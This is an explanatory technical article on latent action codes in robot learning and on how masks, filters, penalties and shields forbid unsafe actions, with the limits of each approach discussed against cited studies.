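# Forbidding Unsafe Actions in a Learned Latent Action Space or in the Real Control Space

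## What are latent action codes, and how do they become motor commands?

A latent action code is a learned variable that represents the change between two frames of a video. Robotics researchers use these codes because video is plentiful and robot data is scarce. A clip of someone stacking bowls shows what happened to the hand and bowls but doesn't record any motor commands. A neural network can still use the frames alone to learn a compact label for the change. A robot's policy, the program that selects the robot's next action, can then learn to choose among these labels. A smaller network, the action decoder, converts the chosen label into motor commands.

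To rule out unsafe behavior, a designer can forbid certain codes or check the decoder's motor commands. These may not be equivalent, because one code can have different effects in different states. For example, "hand moves left" is harmless over an empty table but breaks a glass if one is in the way. A constraint is faithful if it blocks everything the designer wants blocked and nothing else. How faithful a ban on codes can be depends on where the codes come from and what happens to them afterwards.

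The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. The agent then receives a numerical reward $r$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing actions. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected sum of rewards, giving later rewards less weight. Imitation learning instead trains the policy to copy an expert, without using a reward. For a robot, $a$ is the motor command, such as a velocity, a torque, or a small displacement of the hand. Robots rarely have access to the full state, so the policy usually works from a camera image $o$ (for observation), which leaves out things like the weight of a bottle. Latent action systems put a second set of actions, the codes $z$, between the image and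 the command.

### Learning codes from video

Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, set out the recipe that most later systems follow, under the name LAPO. It trains two networks together. The inverse dynamics model $I$ receives an earlier and a later frame and outputs a code. The forward dynamics model $F$ receives the earlier frame and the code, and predicts the later frame:

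$$z_t = I(o_t, o_{t+k}), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+k} = F(o_t, z_t).$$

Here $k$ is the gap between the frames, which is a single step in LAPO and about a second of video in some robot systems. Training minimizes the error in the predicted frame, so it needs no action labels.

Left like that, the pair would probably settle on a useless solution, in which $I$ copies the whole later frame into $z$ and $F$ passes it straight through. The remedy is a bottleneck. If $z$ can carry only a little information, and $F$ already has the earlier frame, then the best use of $z$ is to encode the difference between the two. Bu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning*, compared 41 variants of the recipe and wrote the general loss as

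$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert o_{t+k} - F(o_t, z_t) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how hard the bottleneck squeezes. For a discrete bottleneck, the system keeps a codebook of vectors and replaces each $z_t$ with the nearest entry $e_j$. The extra term is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \lVert \text{sg}[z_t] - e_j \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z_t - \text{sg}[e_j] \rVert_2^2,$$

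with $\text{sg}$ marking a quantity that the update treats as a constant. The left-hand part pulls the codebook entry toward the network's output, and the right-hand part pulls the output toward the entry. For a continuous bottleneck, $I$ outputs a probability distribution over vectors, and the extra term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between that distribution and a standard Gaussian.

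Neither a codebook nor a continuous space did best throughout the tests that Bu and colleagues ran. The codebook did best when the robot started from unfamiliar positions, with 52% success against 43 to 47% for the alternatives, but it did slightly worse than they did on two-armed tasks. The difference matters more for forbidding codes, because someone can forbid a codebook's entries one by one but would have to decide where each forbidden region begins and ends in a continuous space.

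Even when latent actions come from a codebook, there can be too many to inspect one at a time. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained a generator of playable game worlds on 30,000 hours of platform-game footage with a codebook of eight entries, few enough for a person to learn like the buttons on a controller. Hsu and Stone (2026), in *ELA*, needed far more for a robot arm. Their latent action is a string of 16 tokens, each with 6,561 possible values, which allows about $10^{61}$ combinations. When they cut the number of values per token to 625, success on two simulated test tasks dropped from 83% to 47%.

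The code captures visible change, some of which has nothing to do with the agent. If the camera moves, for example, every pixel shifts. *RynnVLA-Latent* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives camera motion its own 32 numbers in the code, beside 64 for the overall action and 512 for local motion, but it claims only that its training encourages, rather than guarantees, this separation. Forces are harder to capture, because images cannot fully determine the forces and contact dynamics a robot needs, as the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. A code learned from frames alone can therefore reflect how hard a hand squeezes only as far as the squeeze is visible.

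The loss also doesn't tie each code to one action. Schmidt and Jiang noticed that, because both networks have the earlier frame, a code could stand for different true actions in different states. They added a codebook partly to push the model toward reusing codes consistently. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, proved that under certain conditions, a version of the LAPO objective with an added entropy term recovers suitable action representations.

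### From an image to a movement

The inverse model $I$ needs the later frame, which doesn't exist yet when the robot has to choose an action. So the researchers first run $I$ over the whole video collection to label every frame with a code. They then train a latent policy $\pi$ to predict the code $z_t$ from the current image $o_t$ alone, for instance by minimizing $\lVert \pi(o_t) - z_t \rVert^2$. After training, the robot can act without the inverse model. *EgoLAM* (2026), which learns from hand and head motion, follows the same procedure.

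The decoder is the only part that needs recorded motor commands, and it is usually trained on few of them. Schmidt and Jiang trained theirs on about 200 labeled transitions, and the resulting game-playing agent beat one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning for four million steps. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (Ki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used labels for 5% of its data in some experiments and 1% in others.

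Hsu and Stone used a Franka Panda arm with a single camera. For each decision, the latent policy maps a camera image to a code, and a decoder of about four million parameters maps the code to a short sequence of commands. Each command specifies a small change in the position and angle of the hand and how far to close the gripper. A conventional controller carries out the commands at ten per second, and then the camera takes the next image. Because one code covers several commands, a rule about codes can be applied only once per sequence, while a rule about commands can be applied several times.

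For each task, Hsu and Stone had ten robot demonstrations with recorded commands and forty videos of people. Across five tasks, the arm succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 48% for a policy trained on the robot demonstrations alone. They also swapped in three publicly released inverse models, kept those frozen, and trained a new policy and decoder on top. Success fell to between 8 and 27%, partly because some codes were hard for the policy to predict and partly because the decoder could not turn some codes accurately into commands. With ten demonstrations, the decoder may therefore turn a code whose meaning looks clear in video into the wrong movement.

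Decoders also differ in their inputs. A state-marginal decoder, $\Psi(a \mid z)$, takes only the code, so each code maps to one fixed command (or one fixed distribution of commands) in every state. Forbidding a code removes that route to the command, though another code may decode to nearly the same one. A state-conditioned decoder, $\Psi(a \mid s, z)$, also takes a description of the current state, such as joint positions or image features. The code "hand moves left" can then decode to a different command in every state, so the code alone isn't enough to predict the motor command.

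State-marginal decoders, which translate codes into commands without using the current image, can do surprisingly well. Bruce and colleagues learned codes from internet videos and fitted such a decoder for CoinRun, a simple platform game where "jump" is the same button everywhere. With only 200 labeled samples, they matched an imitation policy that had access to the expert's true actions. The current image matters more for robot arms. *UniVLA* (2025), which plans in code space and decodes each code into a burst of commands, gained 2.2% in average success when its decoder also received image features, because the code alone left some ambiguity about the right motion. *UniLAP* (Yao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the decoder both image features and the robot's own joint readings. It trains a new decoder for every robot, so one code can become quite different commands on different machines.

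### Systems that keep the code and systems that drop it

Some robots trained with latent actions no longer use them when they move. LAPO and Genie dealt mostly with games, and *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to robot arms with LAPA, a seven-billion-parameter model. LAPA first learns to predict latent action codes from images and instructions. The researchers then replace the output layer that predicts codes with a new one trained to predict robot commands. They had also tried keeping the codes and decoding them, as LAPO does, but got worse results, which they attributed to the model's size. The finished robot never chooses a code, so unsafe actions can't be blocked by masking codes.

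Several recent systems work the same way. Zhao and colleagues labeled 30,100 hours of human, robot and simulated video with about 745 million latent actions, trained a policy to predict them, and then retrained its output to produce commands directly. At run time, *ViPRA* (Routray, Pan and colleagues, 2025) starts from recent images, an instruction and random noise, and refines the noise into a sequence of commands. It never selects a latent action code, although the paper describes a decoder that maps latent actions to commands.

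Other systems, including ELA, UniVLA, UniLAP and *WALA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), still use latent codes to produce motor commands. *WALA*'s policy generates one latent token per command, and its action head takes only those tokens as input. Learned adapters translate between these tokens and the video model's codes during training, so a list of forbidden video codes could not be used as it stands to mask the policy's tokens.

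| System | Does the robot or agent choose a code at run time? | What the decoder receives |
|---|---|---|
| LAPO, Schmidt and Jiang | Yes | Code only |
| Genie, Bruce and colleagues | Yes (a human player, or a policy in CoinRun) | Code only |
| LAPA, Ye and colleagues | No | No decoder |
| *UniVLA* | Yes | Code and image features |
| ViPRA, Routray and colleagues | No | No code to decode |
| UniLAP, Yao and colleagues | Yes | Code, image features, joint readings |
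| WALA, Liu and colleagues | Yes, as continuous tokens | Tokens only |
| ELA, Hsu and Stone | Yes | Code only |
| LAPIS, Ki and colleagues | Yes | Code only |
| RynnVLA-Latent, Zhao and colleagues | No | No decoder |

Keeping the code as an intermediate step doesn't seem to hurt performance much. Bu and colleagues trained the same policies with and without this step, and the versions with it did better in 10 of 12 configurations. The average gap was small, 71.1% success against 70.0%, so this is weak evidence that keeping the code helps and fairly good evidence that it doesn't hurt. A designer who wants a layer of codes to restrict can probably have one without losing much performance.

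The codes may no longer mean the same thing at the end of training. In the versions that kept the code, the final stage adjusts the policy, the code layer and the decoder together. The loss measures only the error in the commands, so it doesn't keep each code tied to the visual change it represented in the video. A list of forbidden codes written before this stage might therefore be wrong for the finished robot. When Hsu and Stone fine-tune for a single task, they freeze the inverse model and the decoder and adjust only the policy, which avoids the problem at that stage.

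A prohibition can apply to the code before it is decoded, if the system still selects one, or to the motor command, which every robot produces. A mask, a penalty or a filter could enforce it in either place. If the system keeps a forward model, a prohibition can also apply to a predicted outcome. *LaWAM* (2026) keeps its forward model after pretraining and uses it to predict the latent state some steps ahead from the current latent state and a code. The robot uses this prediction as a subgoal, and a rule could be applied to the same prediction before the arm moves. But because the forward model takes the code as input rather than the motor command, its prediction is correct only if the decoder and the robot actually produce the change that the code represents.

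## How do masks, penalties and filters forbid an action?

Researchers developed masks, filters and penalties for ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses real commands such as torques or button presses. The techniques also apply to latent codes, though the decoder adds complications. Each technique needs a test of whether a command is acceptable in a given state. A mask removes unacceptable commands before the agent chooses. A filter blocks or changes an unacceptable command after the agent chooses it. A penalty allows the command but lowers the reward.

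### The safe set of a state

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 47 studies that aim at hard guarantees and gave them a common notation. The designer first specifies a set of acceptable states $\mathbb{S}_s$, for instance all those in which a drone is inside its permitted airspace. The safety function $\varphi$ then sorts pairs of a state and an action:

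$$\varphi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is verified safe,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The verified safe action set of a state contains everything that passes:

$$\mathbb{A}_\varphi(s) = \{a \mid \varphi(s,a) = 1\}.$$

A program verifies a command by computing all the states the command could lead to, allowing for disturbances such as wind. It usually overestimates this set because computing it exactly would take too long. The command passes only if every state in the overestimated set is safe. This check rejects some harmless commands, but it also rejects every dangerous one as long as the model used in the computation is correct.

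It isn't enough for the next state to be acceptable. A car speeding toward a cliff is still on the road a moment before it goes over, and by then braking is useless. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, give a bare version of the problem: a chain of states $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n$ in which every available action leads to the next state, and $s_n$ is a catastrophe. Forbidding the last step achieves nothing, since the agent has no other step to take. The real mistake was entering $s_1$. The safety function therefore has to demand two things of every state $s'$ that could follow:

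$$\varphi(s,a) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; s' \in \mathbb{S}_s \ \text{ and } \ \mathbb{A}_\varphi(s') \neq \emptyset.$$

Safety follows from this condition by induction. Suppose the agent starts in an acceptable state $s_0$ whose safe set is not empty, and picks any command from that set. By the condition, the next state $s_1$ is also acceptable and has at least one safe command, so the agent can repeat the step from $s_1$ and from each later state until the episode ends. (The last state only has to be acceptable, because no command follows it.) The agent can pick any command in the safe set, even at random, so the guarantee covers training as well as deployment.

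The condition looks circular, since it defines the safe set of one state through the safe set of the next. One solution is to compute a control invariant set beforehand, which is a set of acceptable states from each of which some command keeps the system in the set under any disturbances within their bounds. Checking a command then only requires checking that every possible next state lies in the set. Another solution is to simulate the command followed by a backup plan, and to accept the command if the whole path is safe and ends where a known controller can hold the system indefinitely.

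*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) finds the safe set by solving a two-player game. One player chooses commands, and the other chooses how the environment responds, within the limits of a coarse model. The second player wins if the system ever breaks the specification. The resulting module, called a shield, permits only the commands that keep the first player in a position from which it can always avoid losing.

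Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. The tank holds 100 liters. Up to 1 liter flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in its new position for three seconds after every switch, so opening it could add 6 liters before it can be closed again. This is safe at 93 liters, where the level would reach at most 99, but at 94 it could reach 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 liters. Near the bottom, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that it forbids a command only if some environment that fits the model could turn that command into a violation.

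Which actions are safe depends on the state, even for real commands. "Open the valve" means the same thing and has the same physical effect at 93 liters as at 94, yet it is safe in one state and unsafe in the other. A designer who moves a constraint from latent codes to real commands therefore can't count on a fixed list of forbidden commands being enough. Some limits are fixed, such as a cap on total motor power, but a fixed list that prevented every overflow or collision would also forbid a great deal of harmless behavior.

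The state needed to compute a mask can include the recent past. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2022) trained an agent to control a simulated intersection by choosing among eight combinations of red and green lights. The mask depends on which combination is showing and for how long. One combination gives both pedestrians and cars a green light, and the agent can't switch from it to the cars-only combination until ten seconds have passed, so that people have time to cross. A mask computed only from a snapshot of the intersection would get this rule wrong, because the snapshot wouldn't include the timer.

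### Masks

When the agent chooses from a list, a mask sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest so that they again sum to one:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in \mathbb{A}_\varphi(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

The policy network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Before this step, the program replaces the score of a forbidden action with a huge negative number. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that have equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.25. Forbidding one raises the others to 0.33 each.

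The mask also changes learning. A policy gradient algorithm raises the scores of actions that turned out well and lowers those of the others, but a state where an action is masked contributes no update to that action's score. Huang and Ontañón proved that the resulting update is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy, so the agent learns in the ordinary way in a smaller action space.

If the safe set is empty, the formula divides by zero, so Shperberg and colleagues add a default policy for that case. An agent covered by the induction argument never needs it, but an agent with an imperfect shield might. The mask also requires the program to test every action at every step. This is easy with eight traffic light combinations, but ELA has far too many code strings to test this way.

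Continuous commands can't be listed either, so a continuous mask maps the policy's whole output range into the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues proposed a simple rescaling for cases where the full range and the safe range are both boxes with the same center. In one dimension it reads

$$\tilde{a} = (a - a_{\min}) \, \frac{a^{\varphi}_{\max} - a^{\varphi}_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}} + a^{\varphi}_{\min},$$

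where the superscript $\varphi$ marks the limits of the safe range. Suppose a wheel can turn at speeds from −1 to 1, but only −0.2 to 0.2 is safe right now. An output of 0.5 becomes a speed of 0.1. In open space, where the whole range is safe, the same output would stay 0.5. This kind of mask thus makes the policy's raw output behave a little like a latent code, because its effect depends on the state.

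Boxes fit many safe sets badly. A drone with two rotors rises according to the sum of their thrusts and tilts according to the difference, so what is safe for one rotor depends on the other. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended continuous masking to general convex sets, meaning sets with no dents or gaps. Their ray mask pulls each proposed command toward the center $c$ of the safe set:

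$$\tilde{a} = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a - c).$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ are the distances from $c$ to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full action space, in the direction of $a$. A command at the edge of the action space moves to the edge of the safe set, and other commands move toward $c$ in proportion.

They also tried a generator mask, in which the policy picks a point $\beta$ in a fixed cube and the program computes $\tilde{a} = c(s) + G(s)\beta$. The matrix $G(s)$ and center $c(s)$ describe the current safe set, so every point in the cube gives a safe command. Their distributional mask, like the discrete one, cuts off the policy's probability distribution outside the safe set and samples from what remains. This sampling is slow, and on a simulated walker with six action dimensions, training with the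 distributional mask took about 170 times as long as training without a mask, compared with 2.7 times for the ray mask and 1.6 times for the generator mask.

All three need a convex safe set. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but can't go straight ahead, its safe set is in two pieces, and a convex mask would have to exclude one of them.

### Filters that replace or project

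A filter acts after the policy has chosen. In replacement, a safe command passes through untouched and an unsafe one gives way to a substitute $\psi(s)$:

$$a^{\varphi} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1, \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The substitute can be a random draw from the safe set or the output of a failsafe controller, such as one that brakes. With a failsafe controller, the filter takes little computation because the program needs only one safe command and doesn't have to compute the entire safe set.

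Projection instead looks for the safe command closest to the one that the policy wanted:

$$\tilde{a} = \underset{\hat{a}}{\arg\min}\ \text{dist}(a, \hat{a}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat{a}) = 1.$$

If a policy outputs a speed of 0.5 meters per second toward a person and the limit at that distance is 0.2, projection reduces the speed to 0.2, the nearest permitted value. A braking controller would set it to zero, and random replacement could choose any permitted speed. Projection needs a meaningful measure of distance between commands, which an arbitrary list of discrete actions may not have.

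Engineers usually express the projection's constraint with a control barrier function or model predictive control. A control barrier function is positive inside the safe region and zero at the region's edge, and the constraint limits how fast the function's value may fall as the system nears that edge. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead and accepts a command only if at least one plan starting with that command ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe.

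The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues designed in 2017 can either mask or filter actions. The masking version sits before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions, while the filtering version sits after the agent and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. They suggest letting the agent submit a ranking of actions, so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe action and choose its own substitute only if every ranked action is unsafe. The filtering version works with a policy that has already finished training and has no information about the shield.

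Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and steadying a drone that moves in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN, and continuous and discrete versions of PPO), with ten random seeds for each configuration. All the provably safe methods stayed safe. The table gives the results of four of the algorithms on the drone task after training. Rewards closer to zero are better.

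| Algorithm | No check: reward | No check: violation rate | Random replacement: reward | Steps replaced | Projection: reward | Steps projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | 0.94 | −0.39 | 23% | −0.31 | 47% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.13 | 2% | −0.34 | 46% |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 0.95 | −0.19 | 12% | −0.25 | 26% |
| SAC | −0.88 | 0.96 | −0.15 | 5% | −0.20 | 52% |

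Discrete PPO had no violations without the safety check, so an unprotected policy can end up behaving safely, though nothing guarantees that it will. For the other three algorithms in the table, the safety check also raised the reward.

Replacement earned more reward during training than projection or masking, averaged over the five algorithms, but masking earned the most of the three with TD3 (−0.16) and the least with continuous PPO (−0.43). Krasowski and colleagues don't recommend projection unless the designer already has the controller for it. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimization without a solution. Projected commands also lie on the border of the safe set, which often leaves few safe commands at the next step.

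They also tried subtracting a constant from the reward whenever the check intervened. For both replacement and projection, this gave the best average performance in training and the fewest interventions. With continuous PPO and a failsafe controller, for example, the penalty cut the share of steps replaced after training from 27% to 8%. The filter still provided the guarantee, while the penalty mostly taught the policy to need it less. Overruling a policy's actions can teach it other things too, which matters for robots and comes up again with filters on motor commands.

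Stolz and colleagues later tested their masks with PPO on four tasks, and the results go against the ranking. On the first task, steering a point around an obstacle, the average return was 18.6 with the generator mask, −20.5 with the ray mask, −60.2 with random replacement and −71.0 with no protection. Masks and replacement performed about equally on two drone tasks. On a simulated walker with a fixed cap on total motor power, the return was 1,942 with the ray mask and 235 with replacement. The 2022 benchmark used a cruder continuous mask, limited to centered boxes, which may partly explain why masking looked weaker there. The better choice seems to depend on the task and on how well the mask fits the safe set.

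### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

Used alone, a penalty changes the reward and leaves every action available:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda \, \big(1 - \varphi(s,a)\big), \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

An agent that maximizes reward will still choose a forbidden action when the action adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. If a shortcut through a restricted area adds 5 to the expected return and the penalty $\lambda$ is 3, the best policy takes the shortcut. A larger $\lambda$ removes that incentive, but the agent typically has to try the action before it learns about the penalty. Even after training, a softmax policy gives every action with a finite score some probability above zero, and a neural network can be inaccurate in states unlike those it trained on. For these reasons, Krasowski and colleagues class penalties as soft constraints. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a policy penalized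 for unsafe actions may still choose some after training, and say the shield must stay in use.

A large penalty can also stop the agent from learning the task. Huang and Ontañón showed this in 2020 with a small strategy game in which an agent directs workers to harvest resources. For each order, the agent must choose the square of the unit that should carry it out. On the largest map, usually only 2 of the 576 squares hold a unit it can command. They tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid order, and compared them with a mask that removed invalid squares.

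The masked agent reached a return of 40 on all four map sizes. On the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty also reached 40 when the penalty was 0.01, but only 30 when it was 0.1 and zero when it was 1. On the three larger maps, no penalized agent got a return above 1. Most of the penalized agents had almost completely stopped giving invalid orders, but they had also stopped doing anything useful. This happened because valid orders were so rare that the agents learned to avoid the penalty long before they learned to harvest. The invalid orders in this game were harmless, so the experiment measures how well agents learn under a penalty, not how safe they are.

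Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain part of what goes wrong without a mask. Take a game in which "descend" works only on a staircase. Until the agent finds one, every attempt to descend fails, and training lowers the action's probability. The network uses the same weights in all states, so the probability also falls on staircases that the agent has never visited. For a policy with $n$ actions that all start out equally likely, they proved that after $T$ updates

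$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where $s^*$ is the unvisited state in which $a$ would work. The quantity $K_T$ adds up the suppression from each update. It grows faster when the network represents $s^*$ much like the states the agent has already seen. The proof assumes fixed features and scores that are linear in them, but experiments with deep networks showed the same pattern. In Craftax, an exploration game with 43 actions, the probability of descending when on a staircase dropped from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames.

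The agents trained without masks eventually recovered. With the largest network, they finished with a return of 43.9, against 45.6 with masks, so most of the harm was lost training time. Zabounidis and colleagues compared training with and without masks but didn't test tuned penalties. A penalty pushes the policy in the same direction, though, and would presumably suppress any action that is unsafe in most states but essential in a few. For example, a gripper usually mustn't open while it carries an object, but it has to open to put the object down.

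Masks also have a weakness: the agent doesn't learn to avoid the masked actions itself. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the return on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17. In Craftax, it fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Zabounidis and colleagues raised it to 43.2 by training part of the network to predict which actions are valid and using its predictions as the mask. The predictor was about 99% accurate, which is good enough for a game, but the induction argument fails the first time a predictor allows an unsafe action.

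Masking has been described as standard practice by 2026 in strategy games, combinatorial optimization and robotics. Work from 2025 derives masks for robotic assembly from physics.

### Every guarantee rests on a model

To compute $\varphi$, the designer needs a model of what each command can do. The model can be much simpler than the real system, but it must include every safety-relevant behavior of the real system. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant. In their drone experiment, the simulator drew disturbances from the same bounded set used in the safety function. The perfect safety record therefore confirms the proof and the software, but it doesn't show whether a real drone would stay safe in stronger wind.

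A shield can permit an unsafe action if its model is wrong. If the water tank's inflow can reach 3 liters per second instead of the 2 the model assumes, the shield would permit opening the valve at 93 liters, even though the level could reach 102 before the valve can close. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, any behavior outside the model counts as a win for the player choosing commands, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

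The program also needs the current state. Krasowski and colleagues assume that it can observe the full state to within known error bounds, and note that the perception system would need verification too. A robot that works from camera images is far from meeting this assumption. Computation also limits which methods are practical. Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability analysis, one of the more general methods, becomes infeasible beyond about four state dimensions, while an arm with seven joints has fourteen if the state includes positions and velocities. Other methods scale better but restrict the shape of the sets more. Designers also often guarantee less, for example only that the robot will not cause a collision, which excludes collisions that others make unavoidable.

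Shperberg and colleagues tried doing without a model. Their agent keeps a table of state-action pairs that led to catastrophe and never repeats one. Several agents can share the table, so each avoids the others' mistakes. But some agent has to make each mistake first, and it has to be told which action caused the catastrophe. A table is also little use in a continuous world, where the same state almost never occurs twice. A learned classifier could generalize to new states, but it would sometimes allow a known mistake.

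If the agent chooses latent codes, the model must also include the decoder, because $\varphi(s,z)$ depends on the command that $z$ decodes to in state $s$.

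## Does a code do the same thing in every state?

The decoder turns a code into a motor command, and the robot's body and surroundings turn that command into a physical change. The result of either step can depend on the state. Training may also attach one code to different motions in different scenes. Any of these differences can make a fixed mask unfaithful.

A designer can make the decoder state-marginal, so that a code gives the same command whatever state the robot is in. In simulated tests by Ki and colleagues, this lowered task success when all the data came with recorded commands, but not when little of it did. With commands for all the data, an arm moving a cube succeeded in 74% of trials with a state-conditioned decoder and 54% with a state-marginal one. With commands for 5% of the data, the state-marginal decoder did better, at 62% compared with 55%, and with 1% the figures were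 50% and 46%. Two other simulated settings showed the same reversal.

Even a fixed command can have different effects. "Move left" does nothing if there is a wall to the left. In *CLAW*, Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) looked at about 34,000 recorded transitions from Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. In about 78% of the transitions where the picture hardly changed, the player had given the "do nothing" command. In the other 22%, the player had given another command, most often a step into something that blocked the way. Some "do nothing" commands also came with plenty of visible change, because other things in the game kept moving.

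An inverse model's only input is the two frames, so it has almost no information to distinguish a blocked step from standing still. On a robot, an arm pressing against a person might look much like an arm at rest, and one code could cover both. The Crafter data show this ambiguity but don't include forces.

### Relabeling the codes leaves the loss unchanged

The usual training loss can't detect whether codes keep their meaning from scene to scene. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Olaf-World*, a system that learns codes in order to generate controllable video, give a short proof. Let $c$ stand for a context, such as a room or a camera viewpoint, and let $\ell$ be any measure of prediction error. The loss for an inverse model $I$ and a forward model $F$ is

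$$\mathcal{L}(I,F) = \mathbb{E}_c\, \mathbb{E}_{(o_t,\,o_{t+1}) \sim c}\Big[\ell\big(o_{t+1},\ F(o_t, I(o_t,o_{t+1}))\big)\Big].$$

Now choose any one-to-one relabeling $G_c$ of the codes for each context, and build a new pair of models:

$$I'(o_t,o_{t+1}) = G_c\big(I(o_t,o_{t+1})\big), \qquad F'(o_t,z) = F\big(o_t, G_c^{-1}(z)\big).$$

The new inverse model relabels each code, and the new forward model undoes the relabeling before it predicts:

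$$F'\big(o_t, I'(o_t,o_{t+1})\big) = F\big(o_t, G_c^{-1}(G_c(I(o_t,o_{t+1})))\big) = F\big(o_t, I(o_t,o_{t+1})\big).$$

Every prediction is the same as before, so the loss is too. The new forward model has to identify the context, but it can usually do so from the earlier frame, which it receives as input.

Jiang and colleagues state the result for continuous codes, but the argument also works for a codebook, where a relabeling is a reshuffling of the code numbers. Suppose a model has eight codes, and code 3 means "hand moves left" and code 5 "hand moves right" in both a kitchen and a workshop. A second model is identical except that codes 3 and 5 are swapped in the workshop. The two models predict video equally well. A designer who has studied only kitchen videos bans code 3 to block leftward movements. With the second model, that ban blocks rightward movements in the workshop and allows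 leftward ones, which use code 5. Eight codes allow 40,320 reshufflings for each context, all with the same prediction error, so a low loss is no evidence that a fixed mask blocks the same movements in every context. The codebook terms in the loss don't prevent the swap either, because the inverse model can place its output just as close to the other entry.

If a state-marginal decoder always maps code 3 to the command for moving left, banning code 3 always removes that command. But in the workshop, the policy will choose code 3 when it should move right, and the arm will go left. The mask still bans the command, though the designer can no longer tell from video what the policy's chosen action is meant to do.

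Some common additions to the loss rule out many relabelings but still leave more than one. Models with continuous codes often include the Kullback–Leibler term, which pulls the codes toward a standard Gaussian, and represent each code's uncertainty separately for every coordinate. Most rotations of the code space would correlate these uncertainties, which such a model can't represent. Swapping two coordinates or flipping the sign of one is still possible. Flipping the sign of a coordinate that ran from "left" to "right" would exchange the two directions.

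The proof shows what the loss permits, but it doesn't show what training produces. A network uses the same weights in every scene, which probably favors reusing codes. Lachapelle's theorem also shows that suitable representations can be recovered under extra conditions. Only measurement can show how consistent the codes are in a given model.

### How much codes vary in trained models

Jiang and colleagues measured this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the true action from the code. Their test videos came from a game engine that logged eight commands, four for moving and four for turning the camera. Some videos were first-person and others third-person, in different scenes. They fitted the probe on one view and tested it on both. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the probe misses an action and when it reports one that didn't happen. A mask on codes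 can be wrong in the same two ways, so testing a probe on a new view is a reasonable proxy for applying a designer's rule about codes in a setting other than the one it was written for.

They compared AdaWorld, an earlier model with continuous codes, with a model trained by their own alignment method. The method uses a frozen video network that turns each frame into a list of features $f_i$. Over a clip of $K = 16$ steps, the average change in the features is

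$$\tau = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}(f_{i+1}-f_i).$$

A small network $h$ maps the clip's average code $\bar z$ into the same feature space, and training adds the penalty $1 - \cos(h(\bar z), \tau)$. The video network is the same for every clip, so it gives the codes a shared reference.

| View in the test videos | View used to fit the probe | AdaWorld | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | First-person | 0.60 | 0.81 |
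| First-person | Third-person | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Third-person | Third-person | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Third-person | First-person | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Alignment raised every score, but using a probe from the other view then lowered the score by about 0.2, compared with at most 0.1 before alignment. The aligned codes carry much more information about the action, but a good part of that gain is specific to the view. The codes for turning the camera left and right remained the hardest to match. Jiang and colleagues expected this, since the same turn produces different visible motion in the two views.

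At a score of about 0.6, a rule carried from one view to another would block many harmless actions and allow many forbidden ones. The experiment doesn't show how serious those errors would be, because none of the eight actions was dangerous. It also tests codes that the inverse model infers from finished video, while a mask acts on codes that a policy chooses.

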